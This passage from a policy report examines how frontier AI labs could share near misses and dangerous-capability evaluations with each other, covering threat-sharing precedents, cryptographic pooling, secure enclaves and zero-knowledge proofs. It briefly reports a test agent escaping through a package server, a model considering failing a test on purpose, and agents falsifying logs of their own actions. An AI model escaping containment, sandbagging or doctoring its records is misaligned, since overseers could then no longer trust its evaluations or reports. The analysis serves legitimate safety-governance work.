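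The inspectors also asked 17 participants about quality. Eleven said the indicators lacked the context needed to choose a response, and six had to add information from other sources. Some indicators were false alarms. Only five participants called the programme effective or helpful. CISA had no dedicated staff for AIS at the time, and in 2018 its manager could give it only a fifth of her working hours. A later review of 2019 and 2020 still found the information often inadequate, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*.

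CISA has since added the scores, and private participants described AIS more favorably to the inspectors in 2025. But only 10 of the 135 participants the inspectors approached replied, and people who like a service are probably more willing to answer questions about it. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), a review by several inspectors general, concluded that sharing had improved in 2023 and 2024. It also noted that the Treasury, which passes cyber warnings to banks, didn't use AIS to receive them.

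None of these figures measures how many attacks AIS prevented. An indicator that stops a major theft counts the same as one that nobody uses.

### Why members read more than they contribute

Part of the explanation is free-riding, since a participant gets the same warnings whether or not it sends any. CISA officials gave the inspectors some more practical reasons why federal agencies hold back:

- Some didn't want to spend staff time preparing their information for outsiders.
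- Some thought they had nothing new to offer.
- Some would share only with other agencies, or had policies that limited them to their own sector.
- Many security products handled the standard file format badly.

These agencies were reluctant to share even though they don't compete for customers and have little reason to fear an antitrust suit, so legal protection alone probably won't make labs share much. Writing a report takes work, and a lab whose security engineers are already busy will tend to put it off.

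Agencies and companies told CISA that they could handle the volume of indicators but struggled to pick out the ones relevant to their sector, and some preferred feeds made for their own industry. This may be why ISACs have held up better than AIS. Paubox's *CISA gets temporary extension through January* quotes Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's security chief, describing sharing among its members as "in steady growth for years". Weiss works for the organisation, so this is weaker evidence than an inspector's count, but the explanation is plausible because a hospital's security team knows what other hospitals need to hear.

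### When the legal protection lapsed

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, whose antitrust clause is a model for AI bills, also protects companies from lawsuits for sharing information and exempts what they share from public records laws. Its protections lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). They will lapse again on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends them.

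The lapses gave some evidence of how much sharing depends on the law. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) found that sharing slowed in 2025 but did not collapse. Weiss saw companies become less willing to tell the federal government about threats, and a software industry group reported that its members consulted lawyers more often before sharing. But Weiss also told Paubox that the lapse had almost no effect on sharing among Health-ISAC's own members. Both could be true if hospitals mainly feared what the government might do with their information and trusted each other with or without the law.

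Michael Daniel, who leads a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence called the Cyber Threat Alliance, hadn't seen "too much change" either. But in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he suggested that the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. All of this is testimony from people who want the law renewed, and nobody has published counts from before and after a lapse. Daniel's point still matters for AI because labs would be exchanging near misses for the first time, without the years of habit and trust that hospitals had, and a gap in legal protection could do the most harm at that stage.

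An unrelated dispute is holding up the renewal. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long extension to bar officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the act through 2035, and 35 industry groups have asked negotiators to keep that provision. Labs that want a similar law should ask for one without an expiry date, because other disputes can easily hold up a renewal.

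### Where the AI-ISAC stands

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan proposed an AI-ISAC led by the Department of Homeland Security. It would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry. In February 2026, CISA official Nick Andersen told reporters that a draft plan was under government review but had no timeline, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The government does not appear to have opened the center since.

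CISA's position has become less certain. In November, Geller (2026) noted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the task force now leading on AI incidents did not include CISA. Ten days later, the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, but EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) mentions no decision.

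Even if the AI-ISAC opens, it may not cover the findings that are hardest for labs to share. Cybersecurity Dive expects it to handle threats such as phishing, autonomous malware and weaknesses in AI models. These mostly concern what attackers do, which labs already discuss through the Frontier Model Forum. A lab's own containment failure might fall within its scope, but a biological evaluation probably wouldn't.

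*Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, a paper by IT-ISAC, argues against creating a new sharing center. IT-ISAC is the technology industry's existing center, so it has an obvious interest in the answer, but its larger membership would make reports harder to trace to a particular lab.

### The near-miss case: share the pattern

In the near-miss case, where a lab's test agent reached the internet through a package server, the obvious indicators, such as the addresses the agent contacted, would be nearly useless to other labs. A bank blocks a criminal's address because the same criminal may attack it next, but the agent that escaped from one lab won't attack the others. Each lab has to worry about its own agents, which start inside its network and may contact ordinary websites. If the escaped agent had visited a popular code-sharing site, blocking that site would only hinder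 the researchers.

The lab should share the pattern instead, as a detection rule for package servers that contact unfamiliar addresses. The rule is short and software can apply it, as with a criminal's network address. Adding a sentence or two of explanation would address the complaint that 11 of the 17 AIS participants made. The lab could mark the alert AMBER+STRICT at first, then GREEN once the other labs have closed the security gap.

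While it remains in force, the 2015 act might well protect this exchange. Its definition of an indicator includes methods of defeating a security control and unusual activity that suggests a weakness. But the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the act doesn't specifically address AI. Daniel thinks its definitions could cover much of what AI companies need, though he would like Congress to update them.

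### The evaluation case: nothing to block

A rival lab can't use its security equipment to search for an evaluation result, or check another lab's novice trial against its own records. It has to run a trial itself, and to design one it needs to know about the task, the participants and the elicitation. AIS participants couldn't always act on a network address without more context, and a lab given only an evaluation score would have to guess much more. The details it would need are close to being the trade secret.

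The Traffic Light Protocol doesn't solve this. If the lab marks its message RED, the safety researcher who receives it can't tell the colleagues who would have to run the trial. If the lab marks it AMBER+STRICT, the researcher can share it with anyone at the rival lab who needs to know, and the manager who sets the launch date could easily claim to need it. Labs would need an extra label that limits a message to safety staff and forbids any commercial use, which is roughly the rule that clean teams follow.

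The banks' method becomes useful later, once models with this ability are on sale. If one lab closes someone's account for seeking help with a weapon, that person may open another at a rival. Account details are short and easy to match, and they reveal little about how either lab builds its models. But a false alarm would do more harm than wrongly blocking a website, because several labs might shut out a legitimate biologist at once. A person at each lab should therefore review a match before closing the account.

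## Can labs compare findings by cryptography without revealing them?

Labs can use cryptography to add up their near misses, or to check whether a rival has seen the same jailbreak, without showing anyone their records. Employers in Boston have used one of these methods since 2016 to compare what they pay men and women. But these methods compare findings that several participants already have, and in both test cases only one lab knows about the danger. With only six labs, the result of a calculation can also reveal a secret by itself.

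### Adding up near misses in secret

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate something from their combined data while each keeps its own data secret. The simplest version, additive secret sharing, needs only addition and random numbers.

Suppose labs A, B and C had 4, 1 and 7 serious near misses last year and want to know the total. They add modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits of any sum, so 104 becomes 4. Each lab splits its number into three pieces by picking two at random from 0 to 99, then choosing the third so that all three add up to its number. It keeps one piece and sends one to each of the other labs.

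| | Piece for lab A | Piece for lab B | Piece for lab C | Sum | Last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A's number (4) | 37 | 85 | 82 | 204 | 04 |
| Lab B's number (1) | 60 | 14 | 27 | 101 | 01 |
| Lab C's number (7) | 91 | 48 | 68 | 207 | 07 |
| Sum of the pieces each lab holds | 188 | 147 | 177 | 512 | 12 |

Each lab adds up the pieces it holds and announces the last two digits of its sum. The three announced numbers are 88, 47 and 77, which add up to 212. The last two digits of that total are 12, so the labs had 12 near misses between them.

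Lab B received 85 as its piece of lab A's number, but it was just as likely to receive 85 whether lab A had no near misses or 50. The announced sums mix pieces from all three labs, so they don't reveal any one lab's number either. Lab B learns only the total, and therefore that the other two labs had 11 near misses between them.

If labs A and B collude, they can subtract their numbers from the total (12 − 4 − 1) and find that lab C had 7. Better cryptography wouldn't prevent this, because they only need the total and their own numbers. In a group of six, five labs would have to collude to be sure of the sixth's number.

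A single lab can cheat more easily by entering a false number. If lab C enters 0 instead of 7, labs A and B will believe the total is 5, but lab C can add back its 7 to get the true total of 12. An auditor could check the entries against each lab's incident records, but the labs would then have to trust an outsider with the records they wanted to keep secret.

### Pay gaps and cyberattacks

*PETs in Practice* (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024) describes a stalled project by Boston's city government to measure local pay gaps from employers' payroll data. Employers supported the project but worried about the legal and commercial risks of handing over their data, and outside bodies that might have held it feared lawsuits. AI labs and their possible intermediaries have much the same fears. The project went ahead after Boston University offered multi-party computation, which a local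 council on women's employment has used for a study every two years since 2016.

Employers submit a spreadsheet through a web browser during a session of about two weeks. Each one learns how its pay gap ranks against the others', but not which employers rank above or below it. In the latest round, 101 organisations supplied 125,000 employee records, according to Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026). For every dollar men earned, women earned 12 cents less in 2025 and 21 cents less in 2023.

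The project took two years to set up, mainly because the university had to explain the method to employers and make it easy to use. Labs' engineers would probably need less persuading than those employers did, though their lawyers might need more. The system still requires some trust, because the university and the council could in theory work together to read an employer's data. Himmelsbach and colleagues note that the design relies on the two institutions' reputations and legal liability to prevent this.

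The closest precedent for pooling near misses is SCRAM, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for combining records of cyberattacks. MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* describes a trial in which seven large companies contributed 50 incidents. The researchers used a standard list of nearly 200 security measures to identify which missing ones could have prevented the attacks. All seven companies said they blocked unauthorised network ports, yet attacks through such ports caused many of the largest losses. A security chief who learned this would know to recheck the company's own ports.

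By contrast, a safety team would learn almost nothing about what to do from a total of 12 near misses. Labs would learn more if they recorded which barrier failed each time and added up the failures for each barrier. If 5 of the 12 agents had escaped through package servers, every lab would know to check those servers first.

The labs would first have to agree on the categories and on one definition of a near miss, since Wei and Heim's differs from the US government's. In Boston, the organisers have to settle every question before a session opens and can't change the questions midway. If an agent escaped in a way nobody had thought of, the lab would have to file the escape under "other", and its rivals would learn nothing about the new danger.

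Computing on secret data is becoming easier. *CryptDough* (2026) introduces a single system that can run database queries, time-series calculations and machine-learning models on such data. But no group of frontier labs is known to have pooled its findings this way. A pilot described in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) used a secure enclave to run private test questions on a Google DeepMind model, but it didn't compare labs. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report that leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among ways to improve AI security, which shows demand for better sharing but doesn't provide a design.

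### Hiding one lab among six

Multi-party computation protects the data that go into a calculation, but not what people can work out from the answer. Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022), in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, studied this problem for average salaries, including repeated calculations on overlapping data. For example, if six labs count 12 near misses in total, and five of them repeat the count for the same period and get 5, anyone who sees both totals can work out that the sixth lab had 7.

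SCRAM had this weakness too. *Advancing SCRAM* (Magrefty, 2024) showed that SCRAM's combined results could reveal sensitive information about individual companies, and that existing safeguards were inadequate for such small groups.

The best-known of those protections is differential privacy, which adds random noise to an answer so that nobody can infer much about any one participant. A parameter called epsilon (ε) controls how much noise is added. If one participant's data change, the probability of any particular published answer can rise or fall by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε is 1. A smaller ε gives more privacy but a less accurate answer.

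Suppose six labs want to know how many of them have a model that at least doubles novices' success at hazardous laboratory work. One lab can change the count by at most 1, so the standard method adds noise from a Laplace distribution centered at zero with a scale of 1/ε. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 1.4 when ε is 1.

If the true count is 1, the published figure will round to 1 only 39% of the time. About 30% of the time it will round to zero or less, and the labs will take that as an all-clear. The same noise would hardly matter in a count of Boston's 101 employers. The wage study adds a little noise, and one of its cryptographers says in Boston University's *How BU's Cryptographers Made Equity Unhackable* that the data remain "very accurate".

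If the six labs raised ε to 3, the rounded figure would be right 78% of the time, but one lab's answer could make a published figure 20 times as likely, which is weak protection. Repeating the count with fresh noise and averaging the results would also destroy the privacy, because after 50 rounds the standard deviation of the average would be only 0.2, making the exact count obvious.

Publishing an exact count of 0 or 6 reveals every lab's answer. If the count is 1, the lab that crossed the threshold learns that none of its rivals has reported doing so, which is useful when setting prices or a launch date.

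### Has another lab seen this jailbreak?

Two labs can compare their collections of jailbreaks using private set intersection. One lab learns which jailbreaks appear in both collections, while the other learns only the size of the first lab's collection. *Controlled Data Sharing for Collaborative Predictive Blacklisting* (2015) describes two variations. One reveals only the number of matches, and the other reveals the matches along with a record attached to each, which could be a note on how the lab fixed the problem.

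In one common method, each lab turns a jailbreak's text into a number, raises it to a secret power, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime. The labs swap remainders, and each repeats the last two steps on the remainder it receives, using its own secret power. The order of the powers doesn't affect the result, so identical jailbreaks produce identical final numbers.

Suppose two labs use the small prime 23, their secret powers are 3 and 7, and both have found a jailbreak whose number is 5. The first lab sends 10, the remainder when 5³ is divided by 23. The second lab raises 10 to the power of 7, divides by 23, and gets a remainder of 14. The second lab sends 17, the remainder when 5⁷ is divided by 23. The first lab raises 17 to the power of 3, divides by 23, and also gets 14, so the labs have a match. Real systems may use primes hundreds of digits long so that nobody can work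 out the secret powers from the remainders.

A lab could cheat by adding jailbreaks it had only guessed at, to learn whether its rival had seen them. A bigger problem is that exact matching fails when an attacker changes even one word, because the new text produces a completely different number.

In *BinaryShield*, Microsoft researchers Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025) propose a way to match reworded attacks. Their system removes personal details from a suspicious prompt, then uses a language model to represent the prompt's meaning as a list of numbers (768 in one version). It replaces each positive number with a 1 and every other number with a 0, then flips some of these digits at random to protect privacy. Prompts with similar meanings should still share most of their digits.

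In the main test, BinaryShield flipped about 12% of the digits. It recognised 95% of reworded attacks, and 92% of the matches it reported were correct. An older fingerprinting method recognised 80%, and 75% of its reported matches were correct. In a harder test, with the attacks hidden among many thousands of mostly harmless prompts, BinaryShield found the right match 79% of the time.

The noise protects a prompt less than the main test's privacy parameter of 2 suggests, because that parameter applied to each digit separately. For a whole fingerprint, the worst-case parameter is 768 × 2, or 1,536, which guarantees practically nothing. A rival could also make fingerprints of likely prompts and see which came closest to the shared one. Gill and colleagues designed the system for separate services within one company, which have less reason to attack each other's data than competitors do.

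Labs may not need private matching for ordinary jailbreaks, since members of the Frontier Model Forum already send each other whole collections of them. It would be more useful for suspicious prompts from real customers, which labs can't share as freely.

### Reports that wait for a match

A lab that won't be the first to report a dangerous capability might report it if another lab had found it too. Similarly, victims of sexual harassment often hesitate to be the first to complain. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes an escrow, an intermediary that keeps a complaint sealed until someone else accuses the same person. Each complaint also becomes more credible, because the second victim didn't know about the first one's report.

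Callisto, a nonprofit, built such a system, and Rajan, Qin and colleagues (2018), in *Callisto*, explain how it keeps unmatched reports secret even from its own staff:

1. A user identifies the accused by something unambiguous, such as a phone number or email address.
2. The user's computer and a Callisto server turn this identifier into the equation of a line, without the server learning the identifier. The same identifier always gives the same line.
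3. The point where the line crosses the vertical axis is the key to the report. The user's computer deposits one point on the line, along with the encrypted report.
4. When a second user names the same person, the system has two points, which are enough to draw the line and recover the key. A lawyer can then read both reports and contact the users.

For example, the points (2, 11) and (4, 17) both lie on the line y = 3x + 5, so the key is 5. Infinitely many lines pass through either point alone, so one point doesn't reveal the key. Callisto's staff never have the keys, so they can't decrypt a report even if a court orders them to.

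Suppose two labs independently find that their models give novices the same kind of help with laboratory work. Each deposits a report under an agreed code for that capability, and the matching codes unlock both reports. Neither lab reveals much to the other, since both already have the capability. They can then warn the other four labs together, and those labs have less reason to suspect that one company is exaggerating the danger to slow them down.

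The labs that most need a warning are the ones that haven't found the danger, and they hear nothing until a second lab finds it too. If each of five rivals independently had a 20% chance of finding it within three months, there would be a 33% chance that none did and the first report stayed sealed. Escrows can also fail in practice. Ayres and Unkovic mention a Nebraska scheme that let people in lawsuits deposit settlement offers, which received 252 offers and settled one case.

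Ayres and Unkovic would let a victim with an unmatched complaint go directly to the authorities, and a lab should have the same right. For severe dangers, the labs could also agree that an unmatched report goes to a trusted intermediary after 30 days. This might make some labs less willing to deposit reports, but without it a serious warning could stay undisclosed indefinitely.

Deciding what counts as a match is also hard, because a capability has no natural identifier like a person's phone number. One lab might file its finding under "virology" and another under "laboratory skills", and nobody could spot the connection while both reports were sealed. Having labs choose from a short list of codes would make matches more likely but also make the system easier to attack. Rajan and colleagues warn that someone who stole the server's secret key could try one identifier after another until some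 matched, so Callisto splits the key between two servers. With 300 capability codes, a thief with the whole key would need at most 300 attempts.

A lab could also deposit false reports under every code to see which ones matched. Callisto reduces the risk of false reports by admitting users only by invitation and having people review the matches. An escrow for labs could require evidence with each report, and a reviewer could check that evidence before telling either lab about the match.

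### The evaluation case: comparing elicitation

In the evaluation case, only one lab has run a hands-on trial, so the other five have no results to compare. If all six labs counted how many of them had seen novices' success at least double, the count would be one. Rivals would learn no more from this than from a one-line warning, and the lab that ran the trial would learn that it was probably ahead. Sending the warning through an intermediary would be simpler.

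Cryptography could be more useful for checking whether the rivals' elicitation is strong enough. All six labs could use their best elicitation methods on the same older, openly available model, give it the same harmless tasks, and enter their scores into a multi-party computation. Such a computation can compare numbers as well as add them, so each lab could learn only whether its score was within 10 points of the best.

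If the scores were 62, 60, 58, 55, 41 and 39, the two lowest-scoring labs would learn that their methods were too weak, and nobody would have to read the best lab's method. Those two labs could then improve their elicitation before relying on reassuring test results for their own models. A clean team could give similar advice, but its members might remember the method and use it later.

The result would only be a rough guide, since a method that works well on an old model may not suit a new one. A dishonest lab could enter a false score of 90 and convince all its rivals that their methods were inadequate. An outside evaluator could prevent this by watching each lab run the test and signing its score.

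### The near-miss case: ranking response times

In the near-miss case, the lab should send its rivals a short warning straight away, because setting up a joint calculation would only delay it.

The lab could later use cryptography for the part it doesn't want to disclose, the 40 minutes its staff took to stop the agent. Each lab could enter its average response time and learn only its own rank, as employers do in Boston. A lab that came last would know its alarms needed work, without having to admit this to a rival or a customer. The method wouldn't protect the lab in a lawsuit, though, because a court could still demand its original logs.

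Labs could also pool their near misses once a year, as the companies in SCRAM did with cyberattacks. The MIT researchers wanted 70 or 80 companies to estimate the cost of particular defences failing. With only six contributors, one lab could easily account for most of the incidents in a category, and its rivals might be able to guess which lab it was.

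## Can a lab prove an evaluation result without showing its model?

A lab can prove that a particular model got a particular score on a computer-based test without showing the model. Special hardware can do this with little extra computation, while a mathematical proof takes much more. Either method could convince a suspicious rival that a model has a dangerous skill, but they can't prove that a model is safe or verify what people did in a laboratory, which is the main evidence in the evaluation case.

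### Fixing a result in advance

A rival that receives a warning may suspect the sender of changing the result for its own benefit. The sender can rule this out by committing to the result in advance. It sends rivals a hash of the result now and the text later, so they can check that the two match, as Anthropic did with the software flaws that Mythos Preview found. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash.

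Hashing alone doesn't hide a text that others can guess. Suppose a lab runs a trial the size of Hong and colleagues', with 76 people in one group and 77 in the other, and commits to the number of successes in each. There are only 6,006 possible pairs (77 × 78), and a laptop could hash them all in under a second. The lab therefore appends a long random number to the text before hashing it, and reveals that number along with the text.

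A commitment shows when a lab recorded a result, but not whether the result is true. A lab could also commit to several different results and later reveal the most convenient one, unless its rivals keep a list of its commitments and require it to reveal them all. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes keeping commitments to benchmark scores on a blockchain, a shared record that no single participant can rewrite, though a mailing list would probably be enough for six labs.

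Labs can also hash a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. The resulting code identifies one exact version of the model without revealing anything useful about it, so a lab can later prove statements about "the model with this code".

### How a sealed test works

A secure enclave is a part of a processor designed so that the machine's owner cannot read its contents. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops.

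The enclave can also report what code it runs, a process called remote attestation. *Double Blind Evals* explains how this works. The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone verify the chip's signature. As the software loads, the system hashes each layer, and the chip signs the list of hashes. An outsider compares the list with the hashes of the software it expected. The outsider also sends a random number for the chip to include in the signed report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.

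Suppose a lab has a secret model and an outside tester has secret questions. Using PySyft, a program from the nonprofit OpenMined, they could run a sealed test like this:

1. One of them rents a machine with an enclave. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. Both check the enclave's signed report.
3. The lab uploads its model and the code that runs it. The tester uploads the questions and the grading code. Both encrypt what they send.
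4. Each reads and approves the other's code. The enclave runs nothing until both have agreed.
5. The model answers the questions, the grading code marks the answers, and the enclave releases only what the two parties agreed on, such as one score. Then it shuts down.

Approving the code can be awkward because it may contain trade secrets too. The lab can hide the sensitive parts if the software guarantees that those parts use only operations from an approved list, such as adding two tables of numbers, and that no operation on the list can send data out. The tester won't know exactly what the hidden code does, but will know that it can't copy the questions.

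### What the pilots hid

OpenMined tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The participants used the small public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset as harmless stand-ins. The setup hid the questions from Anthropic and the weights from the institute, but it didn't hide the model's architecture, which a frontier lab would want to protect. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes on a joint call, including 71 seconds of computing.

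In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in an enclave on ordinary processors. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip normally used to run AI models. Using ordinary processors instead of a GPU multiplied the cost by about 22, and the enclave roughly doubled it again. The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. A similar drop in a dangerous capability evaluation could make a model look safer than it is.

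Newer GPUs have their own enclaves, which solves most of this problem. The pilot in *Double Blind Evals* ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single GPU, and the report cites an estimate by Nvidia, the chip's maker, that the extra computation is less than 5%. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested the model with safety questions that no model had processed, taken from the reserve set of a benchmark by the organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers in its test. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a score.

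This was the first such test to protect real secrets on both sides, but AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. Google left some of its code closed to inspection because rebuilding the model entirely from public components would have taken too much work. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation report. AVERI accepted these terms, but a rival lab might not.

Enclaves can handle much larger models too. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report a test of GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, on eight GPUs. The enclave slowed ordinary use by about 7%, and by about a third when testers also recorded the model's internal activity. Their company, Tinfoil, provided the enclave platform, so it has an interest in the result. But *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers,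 describes current enclaves as generally unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

### When the chip is the weak point

Anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can sign a false attestation report. Researchers have found several ways around enclaves' protections, and Schnabl and colleagues cite one from 2025 that defeated a memory safeguard. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes its guarantees as "subject to known weaknesses" in current enclaves.

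Enclaves are weakest against a skilled attacker who can physically handle the machine. A lab that tests its model in its own data center has that access and a motive to cheat. The enclave should therefore sit in a building that neither the lab nor its rivals control, with cameras and seals to reveal tampering.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from different manufacturers. This makes the score harder to fake, but it also makes the secrets easier to steal. Suppose each of two enclaves independently has a 5% chance of being compromised. An attacker has to break both to fake matching scores, and the chance that both are compromised is 0.25%. But breaking either one exposes the model and the questions, and the chance that at least one is compromised is almost 10%.

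### Proof by mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement might be that the model with a certain hash answered 70% of a set of questions correctly. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to demonstrate such certificates for a range of real models. The certificates kept the weights private, but the questions were public.

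These proofs work because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Running a language model mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a lab claims that table A times table B equals table C, and each table has 10,000 rows and columns. Repeating the calculation in the usual way takes a trillion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random list of 10,000 numbers, multiply B by the list, multiply A by the result, and compare the answer with C times the list. That takes 300 million multiplications, about 3,300 times fewer, and if C is wrong anywhere, the two answers will almost certainly differ.

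In a zero-knowledge proof, the lab first commits to its tables, then goes through a similar check with disguised numbers, so the checker never sees the weights. The random numbers can come from a hash of the commitments, so the lab can't choose them to suit itself, and anyone can check the finished proof later without contacting the lab.

The checker's work is light, but the lab's is heavy. *Sable* (2026) compares the time that different systems need, measured in trillionths of a second per parameter and token:

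| System | Model | Time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2, 13 billion parameters | 30.2 | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 0.48 to 0.75 | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | A much larger model that uses only some of its parameters for each token | 0.56 per parameter used | Yes |

Newer hardware explains part of the improvement. Suppose a lab wants to prove the result of a 500-question test, with 1,000 tokens per question-and-answer pair, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. The proof would take one GPU more than 17 days at zkLLM's rate and about eight hours at FlashProve's. The same GPU could run the test without a proof in roughly four minutes if it performed 400 trillion operations a second, so the proof would still take about 100 times as long as the test.

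*Beyond Training* (2026), a review from September, found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs, and judged that they required far too much computation for frontier models. That is probably still true for a company that wants to prove every answer it gives its customers, but a lab that wants to prove one important evaluation can wait eight hours. Eight hours would be too low an estimate for a test of an agent that works for hours, because FlashProve's figure comes from texts of about 1,000 tokens, and longer texts take more computation per token to prove.

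Model size is no longer an absolute barrier either. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a provable version of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Storage could still be inconvenient, because *FlashProve-Next* (2026) needs about 32 bytes per parameter, or some 21 terabytes for a model of that size.

Some methods take less computation but give up some certainty or secrecy. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the lab proves only a random sample of the model's layers, the stages through which each token passes. The largest test was a single run on a model with 70 billion parameters. If a lab falsified one layer out of 80 and the checker sampled eight, the lab would have a 90% chance of escaping detection. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to a whole run in 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388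 seconds to prove one on a model with 7 billion parameters. However, each check reveals some of the model's weights, and a lab may refuse to show a rival even a few megabytes of them.

Zero-knowledge proofs also protect the test questions less well than enclaves. To produce the proof, the lab has to run the model on its own machines, so it sees the questions. It can commit to the model beforehand to show that it didn't train that model on the questions, but it could train its next model on them, and the tester would then need new ones. An enclave keeps the questions secret, so the tester can use the same set on all six labs' models. So enclaves are the better choice for most dangerous capability tests, despite their weaknesses. A proof makes more sense when the questions are harmless and the rivals don't trust any chip the lab could have tampered with.

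### What a proven score leaves out

A proven high score is much stronger evidence about what a model can do than a proven low one. A model that answers difficult questions it has never seen has the skill, but when a model fails, the testers may not have brought out its full ability. When the International Network of AI Safety Institutes jointly tested one model, the American, British and Singaporean teams had to record their prompts and settings so that members could discuss how these choices affected the results. An enclave can confirm that a lab used a certain prompt, but it cannot rule out that a better one exists.

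The model may also have failed on purpose, as o3 considered doing in one of OpenAI's tests. A proof would still certify the low score as genuine. A lab can therefore use these methods to support a warning, but shouldn't use them to reassure its rivals.

A score also applies to only one version of a model. To address this, Schnabl and colleagues publish the audited model's hash in a public log. Customers who later use the model in an enclave can check that its hash matches. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, researchers think current methods are enough to prove which version is running, and Anthropic has promised a prototype that ties each answer to particular weights. But these methods cover only the copies that a lab chooses to check. They can't rule out a stronger version running elsewhere or show what earlier versions did during training.

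Finally, a score may be weak evidence of real danger. Rivals given a perfect proof of Zhang's results on computer-based biology problems would have learned nothing about what Hong and colleagues found in the laboratory.

### The evaluation case: a sealed test to support the warning

In the evaluation case, an enclave could certify that the model wrote the advice the novices received, but not that the novices then did the laboratory work correctly. Rivals would therefore still need a clean team or an intermediary to read the trial records.

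The lab could help those readers by making commitments before the trial starts. It should commit separately to its definition of success, its elicitation method and the model's weights, and commit to the results as soon as it has them. It can then open the definition and the results to show that it didn't change the definition after the trial started, while keeping the elicitation method sealed.

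A sealed test could add independent evidence within days. A government tester would write 200 questions that ask a model to find mistakes in harmless laboratory procedures, and agree with the lab on a pass mark of 70%. The lab would load its model and its elicitation prompts into an enclave at a neutral site, and the enclave would release only "pass" or "fail". A model that answers 60% of such questions correctly on average would have less than a 1% chance of passing.

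The other five labs could then run the same test on their own models, and each would learn only its own result. A lab whose model passed would have good reason to run a hands-on trial before release, while one whose model failed should first check whether its elicitation was too weak.

*Double Blind Evals* identifies legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, so the labs should finish both before anyone has a finding to share.

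A certified pass would also tell rivals more about the strength of the sender's model than an ordinary warning would. Rivals might doubt an ordinary warning, which partly hides how strong the model is, but a certificate removes that doubt. The lab could reveal less by sending the certificate only to an intermediary, which would tell the rivals that it had checked the claim without mentioning the test or the score.

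### The near-miss case: a log that nobody can quietly change

In the near-miss case, rivals hardly need to believe the sender, because they can test their own package servers. They need the explanation, which has no score to prove. Cryptographic proof wouldn't make any of the lessons in the UK AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) more useful. The paper reports that after the institute's own agents acted against real people, it tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered how it designs them.

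A tamper-evident log would help anyone who later investigated the escape. Each entry includes a hash of the one before, so changing an old entry changes every hash that follows. If the lab also sends the latest hash to an outside body every five minutes, nobody can rewrite the record afterwards without being caught. This would guard against tampering by agents as well as staff, which matters because METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. The logging software has to run where the agent can't reach it, because hashes can't reveal that an entry was false when it was written.

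The lab's lawyers might object to such a log. It would also make it very hard to dispute in court that staff took 40 minutes to stop the agent.

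## What would make labs report fully and honestly?

A lab has little reason to send warnings to its rivals if it receives theirs either way. Restricting warnings to contributors would give it a reason to contribute, but it could keep its access by sending trivial reports. New US state laws require labs to report a few kinds of serious incident to officials, but very little of that information will reach other labs. Lawsuits and investigations in autumn 2026 have also made it riskier for labs to report candidly. The most promising remedy is probably to give labs a legal protection that American hospitals already have for the safety reports they share.

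### One lab's decision in numbers

A self-interested lab reports a finding when

G + A > C + L + R

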